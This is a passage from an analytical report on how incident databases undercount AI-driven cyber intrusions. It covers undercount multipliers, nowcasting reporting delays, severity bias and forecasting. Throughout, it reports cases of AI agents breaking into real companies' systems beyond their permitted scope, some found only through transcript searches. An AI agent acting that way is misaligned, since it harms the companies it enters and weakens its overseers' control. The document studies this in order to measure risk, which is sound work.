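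Tracing an intrusion to AI contributes most to this spread. Changing only that step in the middle scenario moves the multiplier between 57 and 571. Changing only the share of intrusions that someone notices moves it between 83 and 500. The publication step alone moves it between 57 and 286, and the database step between 89 and 286. Tracing has the largest effect because its range is the widest, and little evidence supports narrowing it.

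The extreme scenarios assume that all four errors go in the same direction, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true share, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier has a 90% chance of being between about 44 and 1,500. But a careful attacker who uses a downloaded model is probably harder both to notice and to trace, so a realistic range should be wider. It should also allow for the guesses being poor.

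### The same calculation for stray agents

Stray agents need different inputs, mainly because their developers can trace them so easily.

| Step | Low undercount | Middle | High undercount | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices (d) | 80% | 30% | 5% | Guesses |
| Someone traces it to AI (a) | 100% | 90% | 70% | Guesses, based on who holds the transcripts |
| Someone makes it public (p) | 90% | 50% | 20% | Guesses; the middle is close to five of the nine known cases from Irregular's tests |
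| The database records it (r) | 67% | 50% | 25% | Low: four AI Incident Database records for six victims. Others: guesses |
| **Recording share** | 48% | 6.8% | 0.18% | Calculated |
| **Undercount multiplier** | 2 | 15 | 570 | Calculated |

Of the nine cases from Irregular's tests, four are Anthropic's, three are Google's, and OpenAI and Meta have one each. Anthropic and OpenAI published their five themselves. The Information, a technology news site, first reported Meta's. Google had known about its three since July but disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it. Google said it had not considered them serious enough to publish, because its model caused no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as a real company. The nine exclude any case that both the developer and Irregular have kept private, so the true share that developers publish themselves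 may well be below five in nine.

The 67% figure for the database comes from the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's July disclosure, two of the most widely reported stories of the year. The database is probably less likely to record an intrusion by a less famous company's agent, so 67% appears only in the low-undercount scenario.

The estimate depends most on the share of intrusions that someone notices. Changing that share alone moves the middle multiplier of 15 between about 6 and 89, while changing the share traced to AI moves it only between 13 and 19. The range for the share noticed is so wide because it depends on how many developers search their transcripts and how thoroughly. In its later review, Anthropic used a two-stage search that selected 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer inspection. A developer could estimate how much such a search misses by hiding transcripts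 of known intrusions among the rest and counting how many the search finds.

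## How does the undercount distort trends and risk forecasts?

Forecasters often care more about whether AI intrusions are increasing than about how many there are. The trend is easier to determine, because if the same share of intrusions is counted in two years, the recorded count changes by the same percentage as the true total.

### Growth

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 attacks from 2025 and 177 from the first 321 days of 2026. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 201, or 2.5 times the 2025 figure. If the list included 5% of all attacks in both years, the true numbers would be about 1,600 and 4,000, and the annual total would still have grown to 2.5 times its 2025 level. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more robust than totals.

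If the recording share changed, the growth figure is wrong:

true growth = recorded growth × (recording share in 2025 / recording share in 2026)

| Recording share between 2025 and 2026 | True growth in attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Halved | 5.0 times |
| Stayed the same | 2.5 times |
| Rose by half | 1.7 times |
| Doubled | 1.3 times |
| Rose 2.5 times | None |

The share of AI intrusions that get counted could have risen or fallen. The publicity after July 2026 gave security firms and journalists more reason to look for AI in an attack and to write about it. But attackers who switch to downloaded models no longer appear in AI providers' records, and a security firm may stop mentioning AI-written code once most malware contains some.

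The list's breakdown by the AI's role helps a little in separating real growth from better recording. AI ran the attack at least partly on its own in 13 of the 2025 entries and 79 of the 2026 entries. The annual rate of these attacks rose 6.9-fold, while the rate of attacks in which AI only assisted a person rose 1.7-fold. Better recording of AI attacks in general would have raised both rates by the same factor, so it cannot explain the difference. Some of the difference may arise because security firms call an attack autonomous more readily than they did in 2025, or because reporters have lost interest in criminals who use a chatbot to write emails. But if the true number of partly automated attacks had stayed flat, the share recorded would have had to rise almost sevenfold. Real growth is a much more likely explanation for at least part of the increase.

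Incident counts can still show a very misleading trend when a topic suddenly becomes newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that mishandled conversations about self-harm and found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. Their estimate of the number of such conversations in the US, based on OpenAI's published rates and user numbers, rose only 1.7 times, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The comparison is rough because there are so few records and because the estimate depends on other companies' chatbots behaving like ChatGPT.

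Incidents can also increase without AI becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell by about 45% even though the number that went wrong rose. The equivalent rate for stray agents would be intrusions per agent run, but nobody publishes the number of runs.

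For attackers who use AI, the equivalent would be the number of attempted attacks, which is even harder to find. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies had become more harmful, and classified the question as unanswerable. The best available source, Verizon's annual report on data breaches, showed breaches at large financial organisations falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the victim was unknown in most of the sector's breaches, and Verizon's contributors change from year to year, so neither trend is reliable.

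### Did data breaches become more common?

Researchers have argued for years about a similar trend in data breaches. In 2014 and 2015, several security companies reported that breaches were becoming more frequent or larger. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 US breaches made public since 2005 and found no increase in frequency or size. A few enormous breaches dominate the totals, so a year that includes one can easily be mistaken for a trend.

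Their data included only publicly acknowledged breaches. They cite informal surveys suggesting that 60% to 89% of security incidents go unreported, but see no obvious reason why the unreported ones should follow a different pattern. That may be true of the size of breaches, but it is harder to accept for changes over time, because US states began requiring companies to report breaches at different dates between 2002 and 2018. If these laws had raised the reported share from 11% to 40% (the two ends of the survey range, used only as an illustration), a flat public count would mean that the true number of breaches had fallen by almost three quarters.

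New reporting laws, growing media interest and additional sources can each raise a database's count of breaches while the risk stays the same. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* that such changes help explain why studies of breach trends contradict one another. They used reports that companies had to send to the attorneys general of eight states, where the rules had been fairly consistent. After they corrected for late reports, the number of breaches was roughly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards in all eight states.

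This is better evidence than a count of news stories, and it doesn't contradict the earlier finding, since Edwards and colleagues' data end in 2015. But companies can report only the breaches they know about. If they got better at noticing breaches after 2020, that would also have raised the count.

### A test on driverless cars

Nobody has a complete list of AI intrusions to compare with an incident database, but California has a fairly complete list of collisions in public-road tests of driverless cars. Companies that run these tests must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly count of driverless-car incidents.

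The two series were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

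Part of this mismatch would exist even if the database recorded a constant share of collisions, because it had only about 0.6 incidents a month. If the true monthly number of collisions typically varied by half its average, and the database recorded a constant share of them at random, the correlation would still be only about 0.36. The database also includes Tesla incidents in which a human driver was supervising, which the state's reports on driverless testing would not cover. The result is therefore weaker evidence of changing news coverage than it first appears, but it does show that a count this small is nearly useless for following monthly changes.

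News coverage can make a falling trend look like a rising one. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. The state's figures show Cruise's collisions dropping to almost zero. In the AI Incident Database, the average rose over the following six months, although not by a statistically significant amount. A forecaster using only the database might have concluded that taking the cars off the road had made things worse.

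### Recent months look too quiet

If a database sorts incidents by the date they happened, its most recent months are always the least complete. Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, measured the effect for US data breaches. Of the breaches that took place in January 2022, five became public that month and another 18 in February. By the end of the year, 91 were public.

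Epidemiologists have the same problem, because a patient who falls ill today may not appear in the official figures for weeks. Their solution is called *nowcasting*. They first use older cases to work out how long reports usually take, and from that they estimate F(k), the share of cases that become known within k months. They then correct each recent month:

estimated total = cases known so far / F(k)

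If 40% of cases usually become known within two months, and ten cases are known from a month that began two months ago, the estimated total for that month is 25. The other 15 probably have yet to become known. Insurers use the same method for claims they expect but have not yet received, which they call "incurred but not reported".

The table compares what was known at the end of 2022 with what became known later. Xu and colleagues give these figures in dollars, at $4.35 million per breach, so dividing by that amount gives the number of breaches.

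| Month of the breach | Known by the end of 2022 | Nowcast | Known within a year of the breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | 165 | 201 | 195 |
| September | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| October | 74 | 139 | 129 |
| November | 71 | 155 | 146 |
| December | 155 | 265 | 272 |

The first column of numbers shows breaches falling by 57% between August and November, but they actually fell by 25%. The nowcast was close to the actual figure.

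The method works less well when delays change. Only 5 of January's 91 breaches became known in the same month, compared with 10 of February's 77. Applying January's pattern to February would have produced an estimate of 182 breaches, more than twice the real number. Xu and colleagues let the pattern vary over time, which reduced their average error to about one sixth that of the simplest standard method.

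Nowcasting also adds only the cases that will eventually become known. Xu and colleagues left out any breach that took more than a year to surface. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) gives the example of a major breach at the hotel company Marriott, which happened in 2014 but became public only in 2018.

Delays are especially hard to estimate for stray agents. In June 2026, a forecaster would have had almost no past cases to learn from, because the intrusions from January and April had not come to light. OpenAI's disclosure in July then prompted searches that turned up a series of older cases. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that outside researchers told the Canadian government on 28 September about attempted hacks on its national archive on 28 May and 9 June, 123 and 111 days earlier. A forecaster who used such delays to correct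 the figures for October would probably add too many cases if developers had started checking their agents' activity every day.

Some databases avoid gaps in recent months by using the date of disclosure, but this can make incidents appear later than they happened. On a chart of the AI Incident Database's records, Anthropic's April intrusions appear in July, when Anthropic looked for intrusions.

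Delays also differ greatly between kinds of AI incident. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for driverless car incidents, but half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 reached the news within about a day. A single correction for all AI incidents would therefore be wrong for most of them. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of its reporting delays, and at a NIST workshop in May, McGregor called for nowcasting measures in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

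Late reports could also change the growth figure for AI attacks. If *AI Hacking Incidents* lists only 80% of the 2026 attacks it will eventually include, the corrected annual figure would be about 252 instead of 201, and growth would be 3.1 times instead of 2.5. The 2025 total may also rise as older cases are discovered, which would partly offset the increase in growth.

### Severity

Serious incidents usually attract more attention than minor ones, so a database tends to understate how often incidents happen and overstate how bad they typically are. As an invented example, suppose there are 90 minor incidents that cost $10,000 each and 10 severe ones that cost $1 million each. Suppose the database records 10% of the minor incidents and 90% of the severe ones.

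| | All incidents | In the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 90 | 9 |
| Severe | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |
| Share that are severe | 10% | 50% |
| Average cost | $109,000 | $505,000 |
| Total cost | $10.9 million | $9.1 million |

The database contains less than a fifth of the incidents but more than four fifths of the losses. An analyst who only wanted the total cost could use it almost as it stands. Applying the overall undercount multiplier of 5.6 to the recorded losses would give $50.5 million, nearly five times the true figure, because it would scale up severe incidents that were already in the database. The analyst would need a separate multiplier for each level of severity.

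US reporting laws create a similar bias. According to Avanzi and colleagues, in 2021 at least 19 states and territories required companies to notify the attorney general only if a breach affected more than a set number of residents, which ranged from 250 to 1,000. Smaller breaches in those places can be missing from the data even when every company obeys the law.

The bias could also run the other way for AI intrusions. A skilled spy may steal valuable data without anyone noticing, while a developer searching its transcripts can find dozens of trivial intrusions. If the database in the example recorded 90% of the minor incidents and 10% of the severe ones, it would contain 82 incidents with an average cost of about $22,000, and an insurer relying on it would badly underestimate the losses. Ransomware fits the first pattern, but Anthropic's July disclosure fits this one better because the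 known damage was small.

Research on data breaches does not settle whether severity is rising, partly because the largest cases have so much influence. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied US and other breaches from 2000 to 2015, much the same period as Edwards and colleagues, and found that extreme breaches were becoming more likely. They described breach sizes with a formula in which the chance that a breach exceeds x records is roughly

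(x / u)^(−α)

where u is the smallest breach included and α is a number that gets smaller as extreme breaches become more common. They found that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Ignoring the upper limit on breach size, this means that the chance of a breach being at least ten times the minimum rose from 27% to 43%.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports that the largest breaches caused by hacking were growing, while other kinds, such as accidental exposure, stayed roughly the same. Accidental breaches outnumbered malicious ones by nearly two to one in Edwards and colleagues' data, so an average across all types could hide growth in the worst hacks. But they also found no growth in the size of malicious breaches analysed separately, so the disagreement probably depends on how much weight each method gives to the extremes.

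Even the severity ratings of AI incidents need checking. Abraham and colleagues used ratings of national security impact as a stand-in for the severity of 75 driverless-car incidents. None received the top rating, although two were fatal crashes.

### Silence

An empty record is sometimes the most tempting evidence of safety. Suppose that a certain kind of agent would cause an average of three intrusions a year if it were dangerous. If incidents happen independently and a database records a share s of them, the chance of seeing none in a year is

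exp(−3 × s)

If the agent is as dangerous as feared, the chance of a year with no recorded incidents is only 5% with perfect recording, so an empty year would be good evidence that the agent was safer. If the database records a tenth of incidents, the chance is 74%, and an empty year would be much weaker evidence.

| Recording share | Chance of an empty record with three incidents expected | Expected incidents that an empty record can rule out |
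| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% | More than 3 a year |
| 50% | 22% | More than 6 |
| 10% | 74% | More than 30 |
| 1% | 97% | More than 300 |

The last column uses the usual 95% standard. It gives the largest average number of incidents that would still leave at least a 5% chance of no recorded incidents.

When most intrusions go unrecorded, a year with no recorded intrusions should therefore change a regulator's estimate of the risk very little. Suppose the regulator first thinks it equally likely that an agent causes an average of three intrusions a year or none. If every intrusion is recorded, a year without any should reduce the probability that the agent is dangerous from 50% to about 5%. If only 10% are recorded, a year with no records should reduce it only to about 43%.

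In the period that Abraham and colleagues compared, the AI Incident Database had no driverless-car incidents in 54% of months. But according to their analysis, companies in California reported at least one collision in each of those months. Abraham and colleagues call the phase with the fewest recorded incidents "No Evidenced Occurrence", and warn that it reflects the limits of detection and reporting.

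A record with no intrusions can be informative if someone has searched properly. When a developer reviews 100,000 agent runs with a method that detects 90% of planted intrusions, and finds no real ones, that is good evidence that intrusions were rare in those runs. It is much better evidence than a year without news reports of intrusions at a developer that never looked for them.

### Forecasts that use incident counts

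Stanford University's annual AI Index report publishes yearly totals from the AI Incident Database. Globaia, which presents its own selection of AI failures, reports that these totals were below 100 until 2022 and reached 362 in 2025. Our World in Data reprints the series with a note that incidents are likely undercounted, especially in regions with less media coverage. The note does not cover how large the undercount is or whether it has changed.

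Recorded incidents grew from 100 in 2022 to 362 in 2025, or about 54% a year. If that rate continued, the database would record roughly 3,100 incidents in 2030, and its editors would have to add more than eight a day. One editor has contributed more than half of the existing entries. The recorded count could fall short of the forecast because the editors lacked time to enter cases, even if real incidents grew as predicted.

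Abraham and colleagues forecast 0.8 driverless-car incidents a month in the AI Incident Database for the year from March 2025. They corrected for late reports but not for collisions that never made the news, and they say their results describe reporting patterns. Their 95% range, −0.9 to 2.5 incidents a month, includes impossible negative values, and they acknowledge that their method is a poor fit for such small counts.

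Mengesha and colleagues use the database count only as a minimum, then build the main estimate from other sources or decline to give one. This is sounder when the other sources are good, as they were for chatbot conversations, but it leaves the reader without a forecast for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

People who reuse incident data can also drop the warnings that came with it. MIT warns that trends in its AI Incident Tracker are only indicative because people report incidents voluntarily. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's outputs, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar conclusion to a "study".

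The choice of denominator can make the same records look reassuring. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. If the number of incident stories doubled while all AI news tripled, the share would fall by a third, but that would not mean AI had become safer.

Insurers are partly justified in ignoring intrusions that nobody notices, because a company that never finds an intrusion makes no claim. Xu and colleagues calculate how much money insurers should set aside for breaches that have happened but not yet surfaced, and for that purpose it is correct to leave out breaches that never will. At the end of 2022, the amount was about $1.8 billion of an estimated $7.5 billion for the year.

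Better detection can increase insurance claims even if the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that suffer 50 AI intrusions a year, and the victims notice ten. At $200,000 per claim, the insurer pays $2 million. If AI developers then start searching their transcripts and notifying victims, and the companies learn of 40 intrusions instead, claims could rise to $8 million. Some of the extra claims would probably be smaller, but an insurer that had set its prices from past claims could still lose money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says underreporting probably dominates the news-based data in its index, so an insurer using that index would need to plan for claims to rise as detection improves.

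### What a forecasting question asks

People who write forecasting questions usually ask whether a news organisation, a government or a database will report an event, because nobody could settle a question about intrusions that remain secret. Edwards and colleagues, for example, gave a 53.6% chance of a US breach of at least 10 million records in the year from September 2015, but their model used publicly acknowledged breaches, so it could predict only those.

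The chance of an intrusion can be much higher than the chance of a reported one. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that a reported AI-agent intrusion will hit a hospital next year, and that one in ten such intrusions becomes public. If intrusions happen independently, a 20% chance of at least one report implies an average of 0.22 reported intrusions and 2.2 in total, which puts the chance of at least one intrusion at about 89%. A hospital manager who read the 20% as the chance of any intrusion would badly underestimate the risk, even if the forecast were accurate.

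A new reporting law could also raise the forecast even if the danger stayed the same. A forecast of reported incidents is therefore much more useful with an estimate of the share of incidents that get recorded and a separate forecast of how that share will change.

### "Catastrophes announce themselves"

A reasonable objection is that policymakers care most about disasters, which are hard to miss. If an AI agent shut down a large city's hospitals, the attack would almost certainly become public, so the undercount would mainly affect minor incidents, as in the first severity example.

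This argument is good for attacks that cause immediate, visible damage but less convincing for theft and spying. Marriott's breach was serious enough to make headlines around the world, but it took four years to become public. Even after a visible disaster, investigators might be unable to establish that an AI agent caused it, particularly if the attackers used a downloaded model and deleted the logs.

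Disasters are also too rare to support a forecast by themselves. If a kind of catastrophe that everyone would notice had not occurred in three years, the 95% upper limit on its rate would still be about one a year. Forecasters therefore have to learn from smaller incidents, such as an agent that enters a hospital's network and leaves without doing damage. Abraham and colleagues similarly write that less severe incidents may precede serious ones. But a database is more likely to miss these smaller incidents than the disasters.

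### Can capability tests replace incident counts?

Before releasing an agent, developers can test whether it can break into a computer system. These tests do not depend on a victim noticing anything, so they avoid most of the problems described here, and they can influence decisions before anyone is harmed. ABC News reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, including about unauthorised behaviour. The company did not need to know how many intrusions had taken place worldwide to make that decision.

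A capability test can also make an empty incident record more believable. If no existing model could carry out a certain kind of attack, there would be no such attacks to report.

A capability test does not measure how often an agent will break into systems. If an agent succeeds in 60% of attempts, 100 attempts will lead to about 60 intrusions and 10,000 will lead to about 6,000. The number of attempts depends on how many people use the agent, what they ask it to do and how well they control its access to the internet. This is one reason why the intrusion rate in Anthropic's security tests is a poor guide to the rate in its agents' ordinary work. A capability test would have shown that the models in its July disclosure could guess a weak password, but not that someone had left a test environment connected to the internet.

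Capability tests are more useful for checking whether a trend in the incident record is plausible. If agents become much better at breaking into systems and people run many more of them, but the number of recorded intrusions stays flat, defences may have improved or a smaller share of intrusions may be getting recorded. Planted intrusions could help to distinguish these explanations, because they would show how often agents get in and how often anyone notices.
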